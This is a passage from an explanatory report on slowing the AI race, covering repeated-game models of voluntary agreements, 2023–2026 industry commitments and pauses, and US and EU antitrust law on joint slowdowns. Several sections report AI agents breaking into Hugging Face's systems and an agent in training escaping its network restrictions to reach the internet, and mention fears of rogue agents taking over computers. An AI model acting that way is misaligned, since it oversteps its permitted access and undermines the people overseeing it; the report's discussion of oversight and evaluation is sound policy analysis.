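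A lead in hardware can last much longer. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have led in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because both require expensive factories and skills that are hard to copy. The contest over chips therefore looks more like a race than the contest over models does, and export controls can affect it more. But the controls can also encourage China to develop its own chips sooner, which would eventually make the controls less effective.

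For economic growth, how quickly people and businesses adopt AI may matter more than who builds the best model. The United States is far ahead in building AI, but Microsoft estimated that 28% of working-age Americans used it in the second half of 2025, which ranked the country 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64%, although it trains no model that competes with the leading American ones. These figures measure how many people use AI but not how much they gain from it, so they can't show which economy benefits most.

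## Can developers slow down by voluntary agreement?

AI developers have slowed down voluntarily, but each has done so alone. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Anthropic later postponed training its next model. Both companies signed two joint declarations on safety that autumn, but neither limits how fast the signatories may develop AI. A joint limit is hard to keep because every company that respects it risks losing business to one that doesn't.

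### What would hold an agreement together

Rivals that want to slow down together need a limit clear enough for everyone to tell when someone has crossed it, such as waiting 60 days before deploying a new model. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague. The rivals also have to be able to detect a breach soon after it happens, and a company has to lose more than it gains by committing one. They also need a way to deal with companies that never signed, because staying careful while others race can leave a firm worse off. In the two-firm example from earlier, a careful firm facing a rival that is always fast has an expected payoff of 20, compared with 40 if it goes fast too.

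Courts don't normally enforce voluntary agreements, so much of the penalty for breaking one has to come from how rivals respond. Economists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times. In the two-firm example (with no extra loss from a disaster), a firm can expect 50 when both are careful, 64 when it alone is fast, and 40 when both are fast. Suppose the firms agree to be careful, and that if either goes fast, both will be fast in every later round. A firm that breaks the agreement gains 14 in that round and loses 10 in each later round.

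Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next round compared with the current one. Keeping the agreement is worth 50/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth 64 + 40δ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds if

δ ≥ (64 − 50) / (64 − 40) ≈ 0.58.

The weight a firm gives the next round, δ, depends on how patient the firm is and how likely it thinks a next round is. A patient firm might have a δ of 0.95 if it were sure the competition would continue. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will win for good in this round, its δ falls to about 0.48, and it breaks the agreement.

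In the extreme case, this round's winner keeps the market forever. Nobody can punish a breach later, so δ is zero and the firm compares only 64 with 50. The agreement also fails if both firms know which round is the last. Both will go fast in that round whatever happens, so they have nothing to protect in the round before it and will go fast then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present.

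A large enough prize can break an agreement even if it isn't final. At a δ of 0.9, the future losses from a breach are worth 90 today, so restraint fails in any round with stakes more than about 6.4 times the usual size. A model that could rapidly improve its own successors might well be such a prize, in which case an agreement would be most likely to fail when it was most needed.

Slow detection also makes an agreement harder to keep. If the rival takes three rounds to notice a breach, the cheating firm gains the extra 14 three times, and δ has to be at least 0.84. An outside penalty makes the agreement easier to keep. If the firm loses 10 for its first breach, a δ of 0.29 is enough. An outside penalty is also safer, because the only punishment in the basic example is more racing.

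### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. Among other things, they promised to have experts test new models before release and to protect the models from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protection against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

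These figures show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their word. A rival would have had the same difficulty, and so would have had little reason to rely on the promise. The figures don't prove that the companies broke their word, because a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero.

The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to a real limit. Sixteen companies signed at first, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. They promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company chose its own levels, and the commitments included no inspector or penalty.

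Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They graded the documents rather than the companies' behaviour, so practice could be better or worse. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising that it would halt alone, which is a more direct test of whether voluntary commitments hold. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, and Anthropic faced nothing worse than criticism for it.

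### From OpenAI's first pause to the White House Accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and was slowing work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model with that ability could attack well-defended systems without human help.

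On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. Some of that work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

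The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but 刘 reports that some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. Altman said he still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect only later ones. Some commenters suspected that "paused for safety" might become a respectable way to explain a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders could not tell whether a pause was really for safety.

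Altman argued that the industry would eventually have to cooperate on common safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone until then, according to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). By September 11 he had gone further, raising the possibility at a staff meeting of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

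The next day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan for doing so, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It calls for slower improvement in AI models without a halt to training. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build the next AI. His second is a fear that within six to 12 months, a large group of misbehaving agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

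His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
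- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also thinks that developers could use a pause to study current models, which show the faults that researchers need to understand. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers had nothing relevant to study.

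Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". But Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and he launched his own AI company the same year. That company trails the leaders, so it would gain from any limit that slowed them more. Google's position was less clear. Demis Hassabis had warned about racing earlier in the year, but his warning did not commit Google to slowing down.

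In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the move a rare moment of agreement between competitors, but doubted that it was a turning point because other forces still favoured speed. One of these was President Trump, who said two weeks later that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

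By then OpenAI had paused again. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company later suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to need to pause again as AI develops.

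On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put their names to it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
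2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of the Accord's recommendations. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. On the same day, OpenAI presented a range of products designed to let AI work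 more independently.

Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with its first embedded evaluators by the end of November. On November 9, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, seven other companies and six governments, including those of France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. TNW reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

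### How the commitments measure up

Only one commitment so far contains a number that a rival could check. On November 30, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Commitment | Defined limit | Way to see a breach | Cost of a breach | Answer to outsiders |
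|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | None on speed | Companies' own disclosures | Criticism | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Each company sets its own | Companies' own disclosures | Criticism | None, though it has Chinese signatories |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI decides when to resume | OpenAI's own reports | Criticism | None |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | None on speed | Outside assessors inside the company | Criticism | A request that governments require the same of others |
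| White House Accord | None on speed | An auditor that each company appoints | Criticism | None |
| Paris Call | None on speed | Some outside testing and incident warnings | Criticism | None |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | Embedded evaluators could check it | Criticism | A request for a longer wait by law |

The Accord is strongest on inspection, but its auditors report to a committee of the audited company's own board, so a rival can't use their reports to check whether OpenAI, for example, is keeping its word. The Accord could still be useful later, because regular meetings give the companies a place to negotiate a limit if they ever want one. They would first have to deal with competition law. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination need government support, and within a week of his essay, chatbot subscribers sued four developers over their leaders' talk of slowing down.

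The main weakness of these agreements is that companies face little penalty for breaking them. Criticism matters to companies that recruit idealistic researchers, but Anthropic weakened its best-known promise in February and still grew quickly. A US regulator can sometimes treat a broken public promise as consumer deception, which would be a real penalty. This would probably work best for a specific promise like the 14-day wait, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a general promise to be responsible.

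Chinese developers remain outside the Accord. Amodei responds that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as export controls, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. A single six-week delay would use up about a fifth of an average lead of seven months. This response would not be enough for repeated delays, particularly if developers outside the agreement kept working at full speed.

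### Choosing the referee and freezing the lead

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and that Amodei believes what he writes, but he objects to letting the industry choose its own overseers. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

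Karpf argues that lower pay also makes evaluators less independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects an evaluator with the same skills, working alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth as much, to apply for one of those jobs eventually, and so to hesitate to offend the company. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR, the evaluator that Amodei gives as an example, too small and too close to the industry. Gyges adds that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

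Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, which would give the evaluators some of the authority that bank supervisors have. Even an evaluator with no power to stop a company can expose a breach, which helps because slow detection is one reason agreements break down. But this works only if the evaluator can report a breach without the company's permission. Anyone judging Anthropic's arrangement should therefore ask who chooses and pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and what they may publish.

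Karpf's other complaint is that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already winning. Whether a slowdown would freeze its lead depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's best model scores 60 on some test and a rival's scores 54, and an agreement lets each improve by one point a month. The rival will stay six points behind while the agreement lasts. If both improve at the same pace but the agreement instead stops everyone at 62 until they can show that going further is safe, the leader has to wait after two months, and the rival catches up after eight.

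Amodei's plan mentions limits on the rate of progress, so it is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its lead. But that suspicion fits Anthropic's separate actions less well. Embedded evaluators, the 14-day wait and a delay in training bind only Anthropic, and a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have no reason to adopt them first. However, these measures may have cost Anthropic little money. Parekh reports that its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news of the wait, so investors evidently didn't expect the wait to hurt the business much.

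Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver should stop, but Häggström thinks Anthropic has offered only to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks. The real delay could be shorter, since Anthropic can use its older models for research while it waits.

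Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a different objection, that Anthropic still races to build superintelligence so that it can influence its competitors, and that this leads them to race as well. Amodei admits that a company doesn't have to be first to set an example, which weakens the case for staying ahead, but he argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Their disagreement is mainly about how much one developer's restraint changes what others do. In Gan's model, described earlier, a cut by one developer lowers the risk only about a quarter as much as a joint cut.

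### Have developers slowed down?

Release dates show no slowing through November 2026. Gibson reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's launch to strengthen its safeguards, but the delay was short. Siddiqui reports that by September 11, five weeks after OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra, heavy use of the model had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Google's run of autumn releases and Anthropic's return to first place, described earlier, also came after Amodei's essay. OpenAI had followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

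Capabilities also kept growing. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index rose seven points in less than six weeks, from 58 on October 27 to 65 in early December, on almost the same test. This does not look like restraint, but the index changed in October, so we can't use it to compare this pace with the pace before Amodei's essay.

It is too early to conclude that the pauses had no effect. A developer trains a model months before releasing it, and Altman had said that OpenAI's August pause would affect only later releases. Progress might also have been faster without the pauses. Anthropic's strongest measures are more recent. It announced the 14-day wait on November 30, and Parekh reports that it also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

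The effect of that delay should become visible in 2027. If Anthropic's next model arrives six weeks late and its rivals keep to their usual schedules, the delay will have changed who is ahead without slowing the race. If OpenAI or Google also waits, and lets outsiders confirm it, the companies will have the beginnings of an agreement.

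## Does competition law forbid a joint slowdown?

US competition law probably bars AI developers from agreeing to slow down, even for safety, though no court has ruled on such an agreement. Each company can legally slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and companies can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows everyone. But a company that slows down alone might lose customers, and Congress might not act.

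### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, since a factory that promises its output to one buyer can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court has therefore held since 1911 that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints.

Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal in themselves, or "per se", because such agreements nearly always hurt customers. Examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff only has to prove that the rivals made the agreement, and the rivals can't defend it by showing that they meant well or did some good.

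Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by letting them make a product that none could make alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefit.

A cartel usually limits output by selling fewer barrels or cars. AI developers that slowed down together could still serve every customer, but with a worse product than competition would have produced. Suppose a better model would be worth $5 a month more to a subscriber at the same price. If the developers agree to delay it by two months, she loses $10 in value. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that an agreement to restrict early access to new models could resemble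 a limit on output, and so might be illegal per se.

Judges usually reserve that treatment for kinds of agreement they know well, and a joint limit on AI research would be new to them. They might apply the rule of reason instead, but Just Security adds that public-safety arguments do poorly under that rule too.

Companies that lose a private suit have to pay three times the harm they caused, and each participant is liable for the whole amount. If 50 million subscribers each lost $10, the damages would come to $1.5 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges against cartels, though it normally does so for secret schemes such as price-fixing.

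### The subscribers' suit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower progress, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026), three of them are lawyers (Charles Buist and Nick Spetsas, who practise in Florida, and Cheyenne Hunt), and the fourth, Christine Bullock, lives in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

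The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their agreement largely in public. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably to Amodei's essay the day he published it, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for AI rules, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

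The companies did not immediately comment. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that on October 3 the case, Buist v. Anthropic, was still at the complaint stage and the court had not certified a class.

The companies' most obvious defence is that they never agreed to anything. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that the suit could not proceed because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. Rivals can legally and knowingly behave alike, so a complaint must contain facts that make an actual agreement plausible.

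Each side can use Altman's reply to Amodei. He welcomed a federal framework for safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs can present this as a promise to act with rivals without permission. But Altman named no pace, date or model, so it is hard to say what he would have agreed to.

Three days later OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety steps, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Such contacts give rivals an opportunity to agree to slow down, though they don't prove that the rivals did so. Courts also look for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. A long pause that would ruin a company unless its rivals paused too could count as evidence of a deal. OpenAI's pauses are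 easier to explain without a deal, since its agents had broken into or reached systems they should not have.

Speaking in public does not fully protect a company either. Under a separate law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors on a call how the company would price if its only rival stopped competing for Valassis's customers. Valassis settled. A developer that publicly promises to wait if its rivals do comes closer to such an invitation than one that simply waits.

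A recent oil case is encouraging for the AI subscribers. Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims* reports that a federal judge in New Mexico let most of a suit proceed against Hess, Pioneer, Continental and other companies for allegedly conspiring to slow shale oil production. But cutting oil production raises a visible market price, while the subscribers would have to show what a model would have been worth if it had arrived sooner. Damages are also hard to prove when no slowdown is visible, although a court can forbid an illegal agreement before it has cost anyone money.

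### Asking for a law together

The plaintiffs' concession about asking Congress follows settled law. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the truckers. It held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the companies want to hurt a rival. AI developers can therefore campaign together for a law requiring a waiting period before release, even if it would burden newcomers more than them.

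AI developers could not jointly stop work to pressure Congress into passing a law they wanted. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal per se. The lawyers could lobby for higher fees, but they could not jointly withhold their services to get them.

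Official encouragement also offers little protection. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorized the scheme. Trump's presence at the signing of the White House Accord would not by itself make a joint slowdown legal. But the Accord gives a plaintiff little to attack, because it does not limit anyone's speed.

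### Does safety excuse an agreement?

The most relevant case is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do poor, hurried work, making buildings and bridges less safe.

The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition is good, so companies could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful. The Court refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services, writing that this would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

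The usual argument for slowing an AI race is very similar. Developers who want a joint slowdown believe that competition makes them cut safety and that bystanders will suffer as a result. In the earlier two-firm example, an agreement to be careful removes a 20% chance of disaster, but a court that followed the engineers' case would not weigh that benefit against the customers' loss. In a 2021 case about pay for college athletes, the Court repeated that companies seeking special treatment for social goals should ask Congress.

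Developers could argue more narrowly that the 1978 ruling left room for professional rules that promote competition, and that a common safety test might do so by letting customers compare models. They could add that the engineers banned price talks for every project, however simple, whereas a limit on one dangerous ability would leave most competition unaffected. These arguments are more persuasive for a shared test than for a shared delay.

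Two cases about cars show why officials distrust agreements on the pace of technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing smog controls and not to install new devices before set dates. It also alleged that one device that reduced engine fumes could have gone into cars across the country for 1962, but the companies agreed to wait until 1963. The defendants settled later in 1969 without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

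In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. For more than five years, they and Daimler had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of its tanks and the distance a car should travel between refills, which let them avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any agreement on prices.

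Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protected the public, AI developers would be holding back technology that might endanger it. That moral difference is important, but it is less clear in practice because a more capable model can also protect people, as Anthropic's Mythos did by finding software flaws. An agreement to delay such models would also delay the repairs, and a regulator would have trouble telling from outside whether the developers had chosen the release date for safety or for profit.

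### Europe

The EU's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development". It therefore covers a joint slowdown even more clearly than the Sherman Act does. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking this rule.

European law also has a written exception. An agreement is legal if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not eliminate it in much of the market. Guidelines from 2023 let companies count some benefits to society if the people who gain are largely the people who buy the product. Developers could argue that more than a billion people use AI and all of them would gain from avoiding a catastrophe. No EU court has tested that argument,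 and it would be hard to prove how much risk a particular delay had removed.

### What rivals may already do together

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to technical standards, so developers can probably agree on how to test a model for dangerous skills if each remains free to decide when to release its own models. In the diesel case, the Commission told the carmakers that they could standardize the AdBlue filler neck and discuss the quality of the fluid. Standards become legally risky when companies use them to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against plastic pipe. They won the vote by 394 to 390, but the Supreme Court ruled against them, refusing to treat their campaign as lobbying protected from antitrust law.

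Rivals may also share warnings about threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about hackers. Some companies were still unsure, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law that exempts such sharing from antitrust law. Disputes over the federal cybersecurity agency have held up the law's long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax.

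The 2015 law does not clearly cover dangers that come from AI models themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, shares some safety information. But its director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (training a model on a rival's answers) and had not discussed how to counter it. His members would benefit from an exemption, so he has a reason to stress the legal obstacle, and rivalry may also keep them from talking. Still, one would expect lawyers to advise silence when the penalty is triple damages.

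Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to coordination than the debate suggests. His article *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, limits damages to the actual harm when companies report their joint research to the government. But AI safety researchers often need to talk within days, before anyone can draw up a formal contract, according to Just Security.

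### A waiver, an exemption or advice

Congress or regulators could give companies more certainty. Proposals for doing so differ in whether they cover a joint delay and whether they stop private suits like the subscribers'.

| Proposal | Joint delay | Private suits |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiver | Covers safety conversations only | Stops them only if Congress makes it law |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Covered, after notice to the Justice Department | Gives companies a defence, which they must prove |
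| General guidance from regulators | Could explain which delays they would challenge | Does not stop them |
| Advance letter about one plan | Could cover a specific delay | Does not stop them |

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would go much further. Banks promoted it as a way for American companies to defend themselves together against Chinese theft in an AI race that "America can't afford to lose" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). But the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also let rivals agree to delay or limit the training, testing and release of AI.

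Such an agreement would have to address a listed risk, such as theft by a hostile country, help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, or AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. Self-improving AI would count if it created a substantial risk of one of these. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand but would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall danger.

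A Just Security article, whose two contributors work with a group that advised the bill's sponsors, gives an example of how the bill could help. Developers now give the government up to 30 days to test a new model. If several wanted to allow 90 days but feared losing business by doing so alone, the bill would let them agree to do it together.

The bill could also make agreements easier to keep. Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that illegally restrain trade, so developers can't safely sign a slowdown agreement that requires whoever breaks it to pay damages. With an exemption they probably could, and the damages would provide the outside penalty that voluntary agreements lack.

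The "exclusive purpose" test may be the bill's weakest point, because slowing down can be profitable. Suppose each of three developers spends $10 billion on a new model only to keep its customers from leaving for the others. If all three wait a year, each postpones the expense without losing customers. An agreement made sincerely would look much like one made for profit, and the public could not examine the companies' notices, which the bill keeps secret. An agreement that froze the leader's advantage would be especially hard to defend.

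The bill has made little visible progress. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Schiff and Banks introduced their separate bill on July 23, and wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) lists it with the Senate Judiciary Committee. One member from each party leads the effort in the House, and a software trade association supports the bill. Unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

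Regulators could act without Congress, but they have been slow. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between rivals at the end of its term. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on a replacement (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026), which they were still working on in July. RAND, among others, asked the agencies to cover AI security. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted them to keep treating rivals who share plans for future innovation as "highly suspect" (a16z, 2026), and a joint slowdown would be hard to arrange without sharing such plans.

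### Who trusts the companies with an exemption

The proposal has opponents in both parties' antitrust traditions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration has dismissed their request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

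Ferguson's complaint is weaker than it sounds, because a company caught in a race could sincerely want either remedy. The fear that companies are trying to shut out newcomers is more serious. In some models of AI races, having fewer competitors is safer, and a company can use that result to justify protecting itself from new ones.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful, while at least one was open to an exemption. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers'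 case and objected to letting regulators trade competition for safety at all, since companies could then ask for the same treatment for any fashionable goal.

The Chamber quotes the experts anonymously and summarizes their views in words rather than numbers, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many specialists accept each one. The preferred guidance, whether guidelines or a letter from the Justice Department, also would not have prevented the suit against the four developers, which is private.

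One expert on the panel wanted Congress to regulate frontier AI directly instead. If a statute requires every developer to wait 60 days, the developers have made no agreement with each other, so they face no antitrust liability for waiting. The statute would also bind companies that would not join a voluntary agreement.

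## Which laws and policies would change the incentives to race?

In the earlier two-firm example, a fine of 25 for going fast was enough to make both firms careful. Governments can also make a developer pay for the harm it causes, narrow the gap in rewards between winning and losing, or change who competes. Governing races for scientific credit and for users' trust mostly requires better information instead, because people can't reward developers for care they don't see.

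### Minimum standards

If every developer has to run the same safety tests, none falls behind by running them. But the expected fine for skipping the tests must be larger than what a developer gains by skipping them. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine in the two-firm example has to be 50 instead of 25.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can order a model off the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

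California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publicity. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The state doesn't decide how safe a model has to be, and a developer can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a voluntary promise binding only until the company changes it, and it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge in February. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

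Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

The best objection to stricter standards is that regulators know too little to write good ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws for this reason. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for mandatory testing, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. But aircraft change slowly, while Google released four AI models in seven weeks that autumn. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to change its tests without a new law.

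### The bills before Congress

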